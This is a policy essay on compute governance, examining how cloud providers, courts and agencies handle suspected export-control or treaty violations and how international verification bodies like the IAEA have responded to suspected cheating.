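A binding order has a legal basis and a penalty for refusal. If the US Treasury adds Tarnbrook to its main sanctions list, American companies have to stop serving it even if they think the Treasury is mistaken. A provider can challenge an order in court but usually has to comply in the meantime. It should also check what the order covers. An Entity List entry, for example, restricts supplies of goods, software and technology, but does not expressly require a cloud provider to close the listed company's account.

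A formal warning, such as a red flag letter from BIS, lets the provider decide whether to keep serving the customer. But a provider might drop a small customer rather than risk ignoring the letter, so a warning can have nearly the same effect as an order without the agency having to justify one.

An informal request does not oblige the provider to act, although the provider's terms of service may allow it to. Such a request can leave Tarnbrook worst off, because the constitutional right to due process, meaning fair procedure, restrains governments but not private companies. If the provider calls the suspension its own commercial decision, Tarnbrook may have only a contract claim.

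US courts sometimes intervene when officials coerce a company into acting for them. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court let the gun-rights group pursue a claim that a New York regulator had pressed insurers and banks to stop doing business with the group because of its views. But that case concerned free speech, and Tarnbrook would first have to discover that an official had called its provider.

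A provider can reduce these problems by asking the official to put the message in writing, with its legal basis and an end date. An official with real authority loses little by doing so.

### From preserving records to restoring service

The table arranges a provider's options roughly by how much a mistake would hurt an honest customer. The last column is a proposal, not existing law.

| Response | Harm if the suspicion is wrong | Reasonable grounds |
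|---|---|---|
| Preserve records | Almost none | Any credible message |
| Check data already held | Little, if the provider reads no customer files | Any credible message |
| Slow or hold a workload | Delay and idle chips | Specific facts and a reason for urgency |
| Suspend the account | Loss of service, perhaps of access to data | A binding order or corroborated evidence |
| Terminate the account | Loss of the contract, perhaps of the data | A binding order, or a violation confirmed after hearing the customer |
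| Restore service | None | The order ends or the grounds fail |

Preserving records is the only step that a US agency can compel with a simple request. Under the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law on customer data, a provider must keep existing records for 90 days while the agency seeks legal authority to obtain them. The agency can extend this by another 90 days.

The provider can then compare the accusation with its own billing, login and network data. Opening Tarnbrook's files at the agency's request is riskier, because a court may treat the provider as the government's agent and apply the limits that bind the police.

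The harm from a hold depends on the workload. If Tarnbrook is training a model, it might lose only a few hours of work and the time its chips stand idle, because developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model. If the chips are running a finished model for a hospital, even a short hold could hurt patients. An emergency may still justify an immediate shutdown. Heim and colleagues give the example of an AI system that behaves like a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine.

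During a suspension, the provider should normally keep the customer's data intact and, where safe, let the customer download it. The date for restoring service should be set in advance, because an agency that loses interest in Tarnbrook may never tell the provider.

### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

In July 2025 the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by the Russian company Rosneft. Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara within days. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, complaining that it had lost access to its own data and to services it had paid for, although neither US nor Indian law required the suspension. Microsoft restored the services about a week after cutting them off, before the court had decided the case.

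The EU had announced the sanctions publicly, so the evidence was not secret here. The dispute was over whether the sanctions required an American company to cut off an Indian customer. EU sanctions apply to companies incorporated in the EU and to business done there, so Microsoft may have worried about its European subsidiaries. Without a ruling, the case doesn't settle whether that worry was justified.

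Nayara was also unusually well placed to fight back, because it was a large company and could sue at home. A small developer renting chips from a foreign provider might have to sue in the provider's country, under a contract the provider wrote. Microsoft could have reduced the damage by giving notice and letting Nayara retrieve its data while lawyers worked out which sanctions applied.

### How banks handle suspicion

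Banks have long had to act on suspicions that they can't discuss with the customer. In the United States, a bank that notices a suspicious transaction normally has 30 days to report it to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. The law forbids the bank to tell the customer about the report and protects the bank from lawsuits for filing it. But filing a report doesn't freeze the account or require the bank to close it. Police sometimes ask the bank to keep the account open so that they can continue watching it.

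Freezing usually has a different basis. When the Treasury puts someone on its sanctions list, banks must block that person's property at once. The list is public, so the customer learns what has happened and can ask the Treasury to remove the name.

Compute rules could follow the same pattern. A provider could report a suspicion confidentially while continuing to serve the customer, so the secret report would do little direct harm. The customer would receive notice once the government restricted its service.

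Britain has a procedure closer to a temporary hold. A bank that suspects money laundering can ask the National Crime Agency for consent to a transaction. The agency has seven working days to object. If it does, the transaction remains on hold for 31 days, and investigators need a court's permission to extend the hold. The bank may be unable to explain the delay to the customer, because tipping them off can be a crime. For compute, a 31-day hold would itself be a serious penalty, since it is about a third of the length of a 90-day training run.

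American banks and other businesses that must report suspicious activity, such as casinos and money-transfer firms, risk more by reporting too little than too much, so they file many reports, more than four million a year in total. A bank may also find it cheaper to close a doubtful account than to investigate it. Heim and colleagues note that far fewer companies can supply compute for leading AI models than provide banking. That should make the volume of reports manageable, but a customer wrongly rejected by one large provider would have few others to turn to.

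### What the US government can obtain from a provider

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, so police usually need a warrant, for which they must show a judge probable cause. But under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose this protection for information they have given to a company. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to bank records in 1976 and to dialled telephone numbers in 1979. On that reasoning, Tarnbrook has little constitutional protection for its provider's billing records and probably not much for the power readings.

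The Court made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) for long-term records of a mobile phone's location, because they reveal so much about a person's life. A company's chip-hours are a much weaker candidate for that exception. Tarnbrook's code and models are more like stored emails. A federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that the Fourth Amendment protects such emails even though a provider holds them.

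The Stored Communications Act adds protection for records that the Constitution does not cover. It applies to companies that offer storage or processing to the public, which would normally include a cloud provider.

| Information | What investigators usually need |
|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, connection times | A subpoena, which may not require a judge |
| Other customer records, such as detailed usage logs | A court order based on "specific and articulable facts" |
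| Stored files, such as code, data and models | A warrant |

The provider can't volunteer even the customer records to the government unless an exception applies, such as the customer's consent or an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. A general fear that Tarnbrook's model could become dangerous next year would probably not count as such an emergency. But a court can forbid the provider to tell Tarnbrook about a demand for its data if notice would endanger someone or jeopardise the investigation.

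These rules affect the pooled reporting that would catch a training run split among several providers. The Act generally lets a provider share non-content records with another private company, so providers might be able to run a pool themselves. Sending all the records to a government office would require customers' consent or a new legal duty. Even then, the provider might have rights of its own. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show police their guest registers on demand, because it gave hotels no chance to seek neutral review before facing a penalty.

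Foreign customers have weaker protection. In 1990 the Supreme Court refused to apply the Fourth Amendment to a search of a Mexican citizen's property in Mexico. An appeals court held in 2011 that the Stored Communications Act can protect foreigners whose data is in the United States. But since 2018 a valid demand has also reached data that an American provider controls abroad, and foreign-intelligence law has long allowed the government to collect some information on foreigners overseas without individual warrants. European privacy law may not make up for this because, as Heim and colleagues point out, it mainly protects people rather than companies.

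Another open question is whether the government can make a company build a new way to obtain data. In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) describe the FBI's 2016 attempt to make Apple help open a suspected terrorist's iPhone. The FBI found another way in before the court heard the dispute, so the question stayed unresolved. Bernabei et al. fear a similar conflict over monitoring software in AI chips and want the software to collect very little data. One of their examples of suitably limited data is a snapshot of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. That seems a poor choice because the weights may be the developer's most valuable secret. A signed statement that training passed a threshold would reveal much less.

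### Ralls and the right to see unclassified evidence

A customer that loses its compute will want to know why. The leading American case on this began in 2012, when Ralls Corporation, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought four companies with wind projects in Oregon, in and around airspace that the US Navy used for training. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases for security risks, objected. President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell, but nobody showed the company the evidence behind the decision.

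In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the president's order requiring Ralls to sell its wind farms had taken its property without due process. The government had to tell Ralls what it proposed to do, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply. Ralls had no right to the classified evidence, and the court did not decide whether the wind farms were a threat.

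Ralls already owned property in Oregon, but a foreign company with no property or presence in the United States generally can't claim constitutional due process. Courts appear not to have decided whether prepaid computing time or a model stored in an American data centre would count as property.

The same court extended the rule in August 2026, in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (Judge Garcia, 2026). Hesai, which makes laser sensors for vehicles, was on the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies" and so couldn't compete for certain government contracts or receive some grants and loans. The court held that this exclusion, combined with the damage to Hesai's reputation, entitled the company to see the unclassified evidence and respond before the Pentagon made a final decision.

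The Pentagon argued that any procedural mistake was harmless because Hesai hadn't explained what further evidence it would have offered. The court disagreed, because a company can hardly say how it would have answered a case it has not seen, and the judges would not assume that an answer would have made no difference.

### Kadi and judges who check the reasons

EU courts have gone further than the court in *Ralls* in examining whether the evidence supports the decision. In 2001, a UN Security Council committee listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as an associate of al-Qaeda. The EU carried out the decision by freezing his assets, and he received none of the evidence.

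In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the freeze as it applied to Kadi. It held that EU judges must protect fundamental rights even when a measure implements a UN decision, but it left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure. The European Commission sent Kadi a summary of the reasons and listed him again.

Kadi won again in 2013, a year after the UN had removed him from its own list. The court held that at least one of the stated reasons must be specific and supported by enough evidence to justify the listing. If the authorities have security grounds for withholding material from the accused, the judges can examine it and consider whether he could receive a summary. If the authorities won't show it to the judges either, the court has to decide on the remaining material. Some of the reasons against Kadi were specific enough, but the authorities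 had produced no evidence to support them.

This gives an agency a fair choice between protecting a source and relying on it. But it applies only to EU measures, so it doesn't let a European customer challenge a US export decision in an EU court, and it gives no direct remedy when a private provider closes an account under its own terms. Kadi also waited almost twelve years from the original freeze for the final judgment, far longer than an AI developer could survive without chips.

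### Xiaomi and later challenges to the Pentagon's list

An agency can follow a fair procedure and still have too little evidence. In January 2021 the Pentagon put the phone maker Xiaomi on a list of companies with alleged Chinese military ties. The listing would have barred Americans from investing in Xiaomi. The Pentagon's evidence included the company's plans to invest in 5G and AI, and a Chinese government award to its founder.

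In March a federal judge, Rudolph Contreras, temporarily blocked the restrictions on Xiaomi with a preliminary injunction, which a judge can grant when a company is likely to win and would otherwise suffer lasting harm. He called the designation "arbitrary and capricious" and doubted that weighty security interests were at stake, according to The Verge's *Judge blocks US restrictions against Chinese smartphone maker Xiaomi*. Quartz (2026) reports that Xiaomi later got off the list through the litigation, as did the chip-equipment maker AMEC.

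The drug-services company WuXi AppTec won a similar injunction from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in August 2026. The opinion, *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), compares a public listing to a scarlet letter that warns others away. The judge found all three of the Pentagon's reasons for the listing factually deficient, according to Ropes & Gray (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *BIOSECURE Act Update* explains that the Pentagon had misread its own evidence about WuXi's links to the state and military. But the order bound only the Pentagon, and the White House budget office could still restrict WuXi under a separate law.

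The drone maker DJI had a harder problem, because the Pentagon had blacked out its entire explanation for one finding, leaving only the heading. A lower court upheld the finding using arguments from government lawyers and other parts of the report. *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026) rejected that approach because the hidden reasons might have had nothing to do with the lawyers' arguments. The lower court may now read the classified version and decide whether DJI or its lawyers can see any of it.

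DJI lost its due process claim four days before Hesai won. DJI had argued that the listing largely shut it out of its trade, a claim that was hard for the world's leading drone maker to maintain. It hadn't pursued the argument that succeeded for Hesai, which was about automatic exclusion from contracts.

Quinn Emanuel (2026), DJI's own law firm, notes that both companies stayed on the list after these victories while their cases continued. The Pentagon had also published a new list in June 2026 that included both again, so a company may win a case about one year's listing and still be listed again for new reasons.

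### Getting off the Entity List

A compute customer is more likely to lose its chips through the Entity List, where the courts can do much less. A listed company can write to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) with reasons for its removal. According to BIS, the committee of departments that adds companies also decides on removals. It can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one, so a single department can keep a company on the list even if all the others want to remove it. The company can't appeal within the Commerce Department.

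In November 2025 BIS removed one company listed under China, and six aliases of another, after "additional information" convinced it that they posed no significant risk. Such removals show that BIS will correct some entries, but they don't show how many mistaken ones remain.

Xiaomi, WuXi and DJI all relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside arbitrary agency decisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export-control decisions from that law. A company on the Entity List can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its powers, but the second argument rarely works. The federal appeals court in Washington compared it to a "Hail Mary pass" in 2022, when it refused to block the listing of Changji Esquel, a textile company accused of using forced labour.

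Courts review the Pentagon's list, which mainly affects government business, more fully than a list that can cut off a company's chip supply. Congress presumably wanted to keep judges out of foreign policy. That is a reason for judges to defer to the agency on how serious a risk is, but a weaker reason to stop them from checking whether the agency has confused two companies or misread a document.

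The *Hesai* ruling might help, because an exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't remove constitutional rights. Garcia relied partly on a 1971 case in which a police chief posted notices forbidding shops to sell a woman alcohol. The Supreme Court said she should have had notice and a hearing. An Entity List entry is fairly similar, since it publicly names a company and forbids others to sell to it without a licence. A court might still treat the two differently, because governments have wide powers over foreign trade and many listed companies have no American presence.

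### Alibaba's objection

The dispute over Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, may test these limits. BIS put Apex on the Entity List alongside Megaspeed in November 2026. Alibaba said the listing was "erroneous" because Apex had "never diverted" restricted chips, and that it would "seek all legal avenues", according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*.

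Apex had close financial links with Megaspeed's group. An unnamed person quoted in The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* said Apex paid Megaspeed and other companies about US$4.2 billion in advance for computing capacity, and that they pledged some of their assets to Apex. The person also said such prepayments are common. Corporate records seen by The Straits Times show that Speedmatrix, one of the other listed companies, pledged IT and network equipment to Apex in June 2024.

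A customer that prepays billions has an ordinary reason to want collateral. For years Washington also allowed Chinese companies to rent chips that they couldn't buy, as Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links* explains. But the pledge could still worry BIS. If Speedmatrix failed to provide the capacity and the pledged equipment included restricted chips, Apex might claim hardware that Alibaba could not have bought directly. This is only one possible reason BIS listed Apex, since the findings behind the listing are unclear.

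*Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*, an article in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, reports that the rule cited a "significant risk" of diversion but no specific violation by Apex. Because the charge concerns a risk, Alibaba's denial, like Megaspeed's, doesn't fully answer it. But a prediction is hard to rebut without knowing what it is based on, and Apex can't tell from the published reason whether ending the pledge would be enough to get it removed from the blacklist.

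Alibaba's recent court victory is of little use to Apex. The Straits Times' *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* reports that in October 2026 a federal judge in California stopped the government from denying Pentagon contracts to companies because they shared lobbyists with Alibaba. The judge declined to take Alibaba off the Pentagon's list before examining the evidence for putting it there, according to Fakti's *Alibaba wins legal battle against Pentagon*. The Entity List is separate from the Pentagon's list. Apex can ask BIS to remove it from the Entity List, and could try a constitutional claim if it can show enough connection to the United States.

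### Secrecy, warning and compensation

Agencies object that notice would let a company hide the evidence. In *Hesai*, the Pentagon argued that companies could spin off assets or conceal their owners before being listed. Garcia was not convinced in the case of a publicly traded company that already knew it was a target. But he left open the possibility of withholding notice when officials can explain why giving it would do damage in the particular case. He cited a 1974 decision that let the authorities seize a yacht without warning because its owner could have moved it.

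Chips in a warehouse are much like the yacht, so officials should be able to hold a shipment first and explain afterwards. In *Kadi*, the EU court accepted the same sequence for a first asset freeze. A cloud account is easier to secure because once the provider has preserved the records, Tarnbrook can't erase them after learning of the accusation, although it could still warn its partners or copy its model elsewhere. Cloud customers should therefore normally get notice before a suspension, unless the agency can point to a danger that preserving the records won't prevent.

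The risk to sources is harder to manage. Tarnbrook might receive an unclassified summary alleging that it shared its account with a listed firm between March and May. Tarnbrook could answer an allegation that specific, perhaps with login records, but the details might also expose the informant. A vaguer summary would be safer for the informant but nearly useless to Tarnbrook.

A judge or other independent reviewer could examine the full evidence instead. Britain uses special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who challenge secret evidence on behalf of someone who can't see it. But they generally can't discuss the evidence with that person after reading it, so they may never learn that the supposed conspirator was Tarnbrook's accountant. Independent reviewers are good at catching misread documents and repeated sources, but they can't fully replace an answer from the accused.

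Time limits may be the easiest safeguard to adopt, and they don't expose sources. A hold could end after ten days, for example, unless a reviewer agreed to extend it. Agencies often need longer to obtain records from abroad, so the reviewer could grant extensions but require stronger evidence for each one, because the harm to an honest customer grows as the hold continues.

Compensation would help when every other safeguard had failed. If the provider held 758 H100s idle for 30 days at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the rent alone would be about $1.1 million. A cloud contract may limit what the provider owes, and under American law the customer would have little chance of recovering the loss from the government. Agencies might fear that paying for every mistake would make officials too timid, or that guilty companies would collect when the evidence was too secret to use. A narrower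 scheme could pay for idle chips whenever an agency failed to justify a hold, but cover lost profits only if officials had been careless. The agency that ordered a wrong hold would then have to pay for part of the harm, which its officials might otherwise underestimate.

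## How does the distinction work between states?

Disputes between governments are harder to settle than disputes between a company and a government. If officials take a company's chips by mistake, the company can go to a court that the officials have to obey. But suppose two rival states agree to limit the size of training runs, and one of them secretly starts a larger run in a state-owned data centre. The provider answers to the government, so it won't suspend the job. No outside police force can search the building, and the International Court of Justice can hear the dispute only if both states have accepted its authority.

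States have verified some treaties jointly, most extensively by sending international inspectors to nuclear plants. Enforcement has stayed mostly national. A government that thinks another is cheating can protest, impose sanctions, leave the treaty or use force, alone or with allies. The main exception is the UN Security Council, which can authorise force or order sanctions that bind every UN member. Either decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto it.

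Lawmakers within a country can choose whether to put verification and enforcement in separate institutions. Between states, the two are separated almost by default, because governments will let an international agency employ inspectors but won't let it command an army.

### A proven violation and no response

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wrote about this problem in "After Detection—What?", a 1961 article in *Foreign Affairs*, when the debate was about how to detect secret nuclear tests. Iklé argued that even near-certain detection won't deter a government that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the reaction (Roberts, 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*). He had already argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), written for the research organisation RAND, that a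 violator must fear consequences that outweigh its gains.

He gave several reasons why those consequences might not follow. The injured state may not want to endanger larger policies by punishing something already done. People around the world soon forget a violation. International organisations can help sustain the will to punish, but a violator can exploit their weaknesses. Economic and political sanctions are more likely to affect cautious governments than adventurous ones.

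Iklé divided military responses into two kinds. A restorative response returns the injured state to where it would have been without the treaty, for example by resuming its own tests. If that is the worst that can happen, a violator can gain from undetected cheating and loses nothing if it is caught. A punitive response goes further, perhaps with a larger arms build-up. It deters more, but it also costs the injured state money and risks speeding up the arms race.

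Some invented numbers illustrate how much the response to a detected violation matters. A successful violation is worth 10 to the violator, a punished one leaves the violator 5 worse off, and monitoring detects 90 percent of violations.

- If punishment follows every detection, the expected value of cheating is 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5.
- If punishment follows three detections in ten, it is 0.73 × 10 − 0.27 × 5 ≈ 6.
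- If detection becomes perfect but the response doesn't improve, it is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5.

Better monitoring does little to deter cheating when governments usually tolerate the violations it finds. If monitoring detects 90 percent of violations, governments have to punish about three quarters of those detected before cheating stops being worthwhile.

Roberts reviewed the argument forty years later and found that states had built many more tools for responding to violations. But he also noted that a violation of a treaty with many members threatens some of them much more than others. Middle Eastern governments took little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian governments took little interest in Iraq's. A secret training run might divide states in the same way. But an AI system that escaped human control would threaten every country, so a coalition might be easier to form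 around that risk, though only among governments that share the fear.

The source of the evidence matters too. Iklé wanted proof that the public would accept as "authoritative and impartial". Roberts describes how American accusations lost credibility with allies, partly because of "Yellow Rain", the Reagan administration's poorly supported claim that the Soviet Union and its partners were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. He adds that some governments may find it more convenient to argue about evidence than to act on it. Findings from impartial inspectors would take away that excuse, but a reluctant government could still decline to act.

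### How quickly the response comes

Harack and colleagues use a repeated prisoner's dilemma to explain the need for both verification and enforcement. Each state gains by cheating while the other complies, but both prefer mutual compliance to mutual cheating. Compliance can be stable if each state expects the other to notice a violation and respond soon.

Suppose each state gets 3 a month from complying, 5 from cheating in secret, and 1 after the agreement collapses. Complying for 24 months yields 72. A state that cheats from the start gets 5*k* + (24 − *k*) if the response ends the agreement after *k* months. This exceeds 72 when *k* is more than 12. If inspectors need three months to find the violation and governments take another ten to agree on a response, the state gains more by cheating than by complying. Shortening either step by two months would reverse this.

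Secrecy can add to the delay. Harack and colleagues note that a state under inspection may want to withhold compliance data until it is less sensitive, while the inspecting state would usually like to see it at once.

### How the nuclear agency handles a suspected violation

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that countries without nuclear weapons keep their promise under the 1970 Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire them. A suspected violation can pass through four steps:

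1. Inspectors compare the state's declarations with their own measurements, samples and camera records, and report problems to the agency's Director General.
2. The Director General reports to the Board of Governors, which consists of 35 member governments.
3. The Board decides whether the state has failed to comply. If it has, the Board calls on the state to put things right and reports it to the Security Council.
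4. The Security Council may make demands, impose sanctions, authorise force or do nothing.

At the International Atomic Energy Agency, technical staff do the checking, but the diplomats on its Board judge the result and may vote with their allies. The Board can also report a state when the agency "is not able to verify" that no nuclear material has gone missing. As with the US Unverified List, a failure to verify can be a reason to act even without proof of a violation.

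The steps can take years. In November 2003 the IAEA reported that Iran had hidden nuclear activities, including uranium enrichment work. The IAEA's Board formally found non-compliance in September 2005 and reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006. The Council imposed its first sanctions on Iran that December, more than three years after the 2003 report.

The IAEA, which has no spies or spy satellites of its own, buys commercial satellite images, reads scientific papers and accepts information from member states. That information became more important after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme while the agency regularly visited its declared sites. In 1992 the Board reaffirmed that the agency could demand "special inspections", including at places a state had not declared.

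A government's tip can therefore lead to questions or a visit, and the agency is supposed to test it against other evidence before the Board relies on it. Secrecy makes this harder. Some governments gave the IAEA documents about alleged Iranian weapons research but didn't allow it to pass copies to Iran, which called the material forged. Iran had the same difficulty as a sanctioned company that can't examine the invoice used against it.

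### The test-ban treaty's rule on national intelligence

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is more explicit about which outside information counts. The treaty has its own worldwide network of sensors that monitor for explosions and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. A member that suspects a test can request an on-site inspection based on data from this network, on its own "national technical means" (its satellites, seismometers and similar instruments), or on both. The state must have gathered its information in line with international law, and the rule covers only technical monitoring, so an informant's account would not be enough.

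The request goes to an Executive Council of 51 states, which must decide within 96 hours of receiving it. An inspection needs at least 30 votes in favour. Inspectors should arrive within six days of the request, because some of the radioactive gases they look for decay within weeks. If the council considers the request frivolous or abusive, it can make the state that filed it pay the costs.

A state can use a satellite image to get a vote on an inspection, but the image doesn't prove a violation. Even the inspectors only gather facts, which the members then judge. The members can recommend collective measures or take the matter to the United Nations.

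The Chemical Weapons Convention makes an inspection harder to block than the test-ban treaty does. A "challenge inspection" goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's 41-member council, or 31 members, vote to stop it within 12 hours. Under the test-ban treaty, 22 council members could defeat a request just by not supporting it. Even so, no government has ever requested a challenge inspection, possibly because accusers worry about revealing their sources or being embarrassed if inspectors find nothing.

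Nobody has used the test-ban treaty's procedure for inspecting and judging suspected explosions either, because the treaty never entered into force. It requires ratification by 44 named states, and several, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. States have still built the sensors, which detected North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017.

### North Korea, 1992–93

North Korea gave the IAEA its first declaration of nuclear material in May 1992. It said it had separated plutonium, which can be used in bombs, only once and in a small amount. The inspectors' own samples suggested that it had done so several times and might have more plutonium than it had declared.

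American satellite images then showed what looked like two undeclared waste sites, one of which North Korea seemed to have disguised. Inspectors could have used the waste to work out how much plutonium the country had made. In February 1993 the agency requested a special inspection of both sites, and North Korea refused. Agency officials showed the images to the Board, which backed the request.

The intelligence showed inspectors where to look and supported a suspicion they already had from their own measurements. Other governments could see the images themselves, so they didn't have to rely on Washington's account.

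The inspection still didn't happen. In March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in April the Board reported the country to the Security Council. The Council asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. The effective response was a 1994 deal with the United States, which froze the known plutonium programme for some years. Roberts writes that Robert Gallucci, the American negotiator, thought sanctions played an important part in persuading North Korea. Since the Council had not imposed any, the threat of sanctions probably mattered a good deal.

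### Iraq, 2002–03

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 after four years away. The United States and Britain claimed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was reviving its nuclear programme. By March 2003 the inspectors had carried out several hundred inspections, some at sites that intelligence agencies had suggested. They had found no stocks of the alleged weapons and no sign of a revived nuclear programme. They had found missiles that exceeded the permitted range, and Iraq was destroying them. The IAEA had also found that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries.

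Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, said he needed months more. The United States and Britain stopped seeking a new Security Council resolution, which lacked support, and invaded Iraq that month. A long search after the war found no stockpiles. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories had come mainly from one informant, who later admitted inventing it.

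Suspicion was understandable at first, because Iraq had deceived inspectors before and obstructed them for years. But a state that hides something from inspectors isn't necessarily hiding a violation. Harack and colleagues cite research showing that Saddam Hussein feared inspections would expose his security services to foreign attack. He had some reason to fear this, since US intelligence had used the earlier UN inspection mission to eavesdrop on his government.

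The governments that went to war treated the inspectors' failure to find weapons mainly as evidence that Iraq was good at hiding them. A check can't correct an intelligence error if the people who ordered it won't lower their confidence after a negative result.

### Syria, 2007

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the Syrian desert at Dair Alzour. Israel had concluded that the building was a nearly finished nuclear reactor and had shared its intelligence with the United States. Neither government told the IAEA beforehand, and the United States published its evidence only in April 2008.

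By the time inspectors visited that June, Syria had cleared away the ruins and put up another building. The inspectors found particles of processed uranium that didn't match Syria's declared material, but Syria refused most further access. In May 2011 the agency concluded that the original building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. The Board reported Syria to the Security Council the next month, over the opposition of Russia and China, and the Council took no action.

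The intelligence appears to have been right in this case. The attack ended the project but also destroyed most of the evidence. The agency needed almost four years to reach a conclusion that an inspector inside an intact building might have reached in days.

Israel could reply that Syria, like North Korea, would have refused the inspector and used the warning to finish the work. Bombing a reactor once it was running could also have spread radioactive material. But usually only the attacker decides whether waiting would be too dangerous.

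### What the AI proposals provide

Harack and colleagues leave open who should do the checking and take no position on whether an international institution is desirable. One state could inspect another directly, or an international body could do it. States could also rely on one another's domestic regulators, with an international body judging whether those regulators apply the agreed standards, much as in civil aviation.

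The checking state would largely judge the results for itself. The proposal is to use automated tests, perhaps with human review when a result is ambiguous. Negotiators would have to decide how much certainty is enough. A foolproof system covering 80 percent of a state's chips might or might not be acceptable, depending on what the other 20 percent could do. Most enforcement, including sanctions and war, is outside the proposal's scope.

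National intelligence counts as verification under a broad definition that includes any process by which members assess one another's compliance. By that definition, Israel verified the Syrian reactor before bombing it. Under the procedural definition that Heim and colleagues' distinction requires, Israel acted on outside information, and verification came later. The broad definition makes sense for governments asking what they know, but it can hide the fact that only the accuser has examined the evidence.

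Harack (2026) later explains in *AI Verification* how the United States and China could check compliance with a treaty without exposing their secrets. He describes a demonstration by OpenMined (a non-profit), Britain's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. The participants could inspect the test code and then run it on private data from several organisations without revealing that data to one another. Because current hardware might not withstand a determined great power, he proposes that rival states jointly oversee a highly secure data centre on neutral ground and run the sensitive tests there. He doesn't say who would respond if a state failed a test.

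The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief relies on companies. Developers would notify their own government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and compute providers would confirm the notification before granting access to large amounts of compute. The system could also limit access to certified developers from participating countries. Providers would do the enforcing. The brief doesn't say who would judge disputed cases and doesn't discuss national intelligence, but it lists whistleblower protection among the means of verification.

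This arrangement might work against a company that hides a training run from its government. It offers much less protection when the government is the violator, because the same government would receive the notification and could tell the provider to proceed.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, have written a survey of methods and a draft treaty. The survey, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, covers ways for countries to check claims about each other's AI work. One of its main points is that physical access, such as inspections of data centres, can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. Al Ramiah and colleagues took most of the mechanisms for their proposed "pause button" from the survey,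 including caps on computation and offline licences, so some of its methods enforce limits as well as check them. The survey mainly lists mechanisms and doesn't settle who would judge a violation.

The draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), goes furthest. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit training runs, track AI chips and ban some research. A technical body would monitor compliance, and governments would contribute findings from their own intelligence agencies, which could support a demand for an inspection. Member governments would judge violations and could respond with measures ranging from trade restrictions to, in extreme cases, force against AI hardware.

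| Arrangement | Who checks | Who judges | Who acts | Does national intelligence count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA inspections | Agency inspectors | Board of 35 governments | Security Council, or states alone | Yes, as a lead to test |
| Test-ban treaty (not in force) | Sensor network and inspectors | Member states | Member states or the UN | Yes, to request an inspection, if technical and lawful |
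| Harack and colleagues | States or an institution | Mainly the checking state | Mostly left open | Yes, as unilateral verification |
| UN Scientific Advisory Board | Compute providers | Not named | Providers could refuse access | Not discussed |
| MIRI survey | States, by various methods | Left open | Left open, though some chips would limit themselves | Yes, to look for hidden sites |
| MIRI draft treaty | A technical body | Member governments | Member governments, by force if necessary | Yes, to supplement monitoring |

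The draft treaty answers Iklé's question more directly than the other AI proposals do. But its strongest threat, bombing a data centre, is least believable against China and the United States, the two countries that matter most, because both have nuclear weapons. Against a weaker state, the threat is credible enough to risk a repeat of Iraq, an attack based on intelligence that inspectors haven't confirmed. Requiring an inspection first would reduce that risk, but the treaty would then need a rule for a state that refuses or delays inspection, as North Korea did.

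### Building the response into the agreement

Harack and colleagues describe kinds of enforcement that states could agree on in advance, so that less depends on political will after a violation. Chips could require offline licences, or disable themselves if someone removed them from an approved site. States could also put important machines in data centres on neutral ground. A government that leaves the agreement can seize whatever is on its own territory, so this would give it less to gain by leaving.

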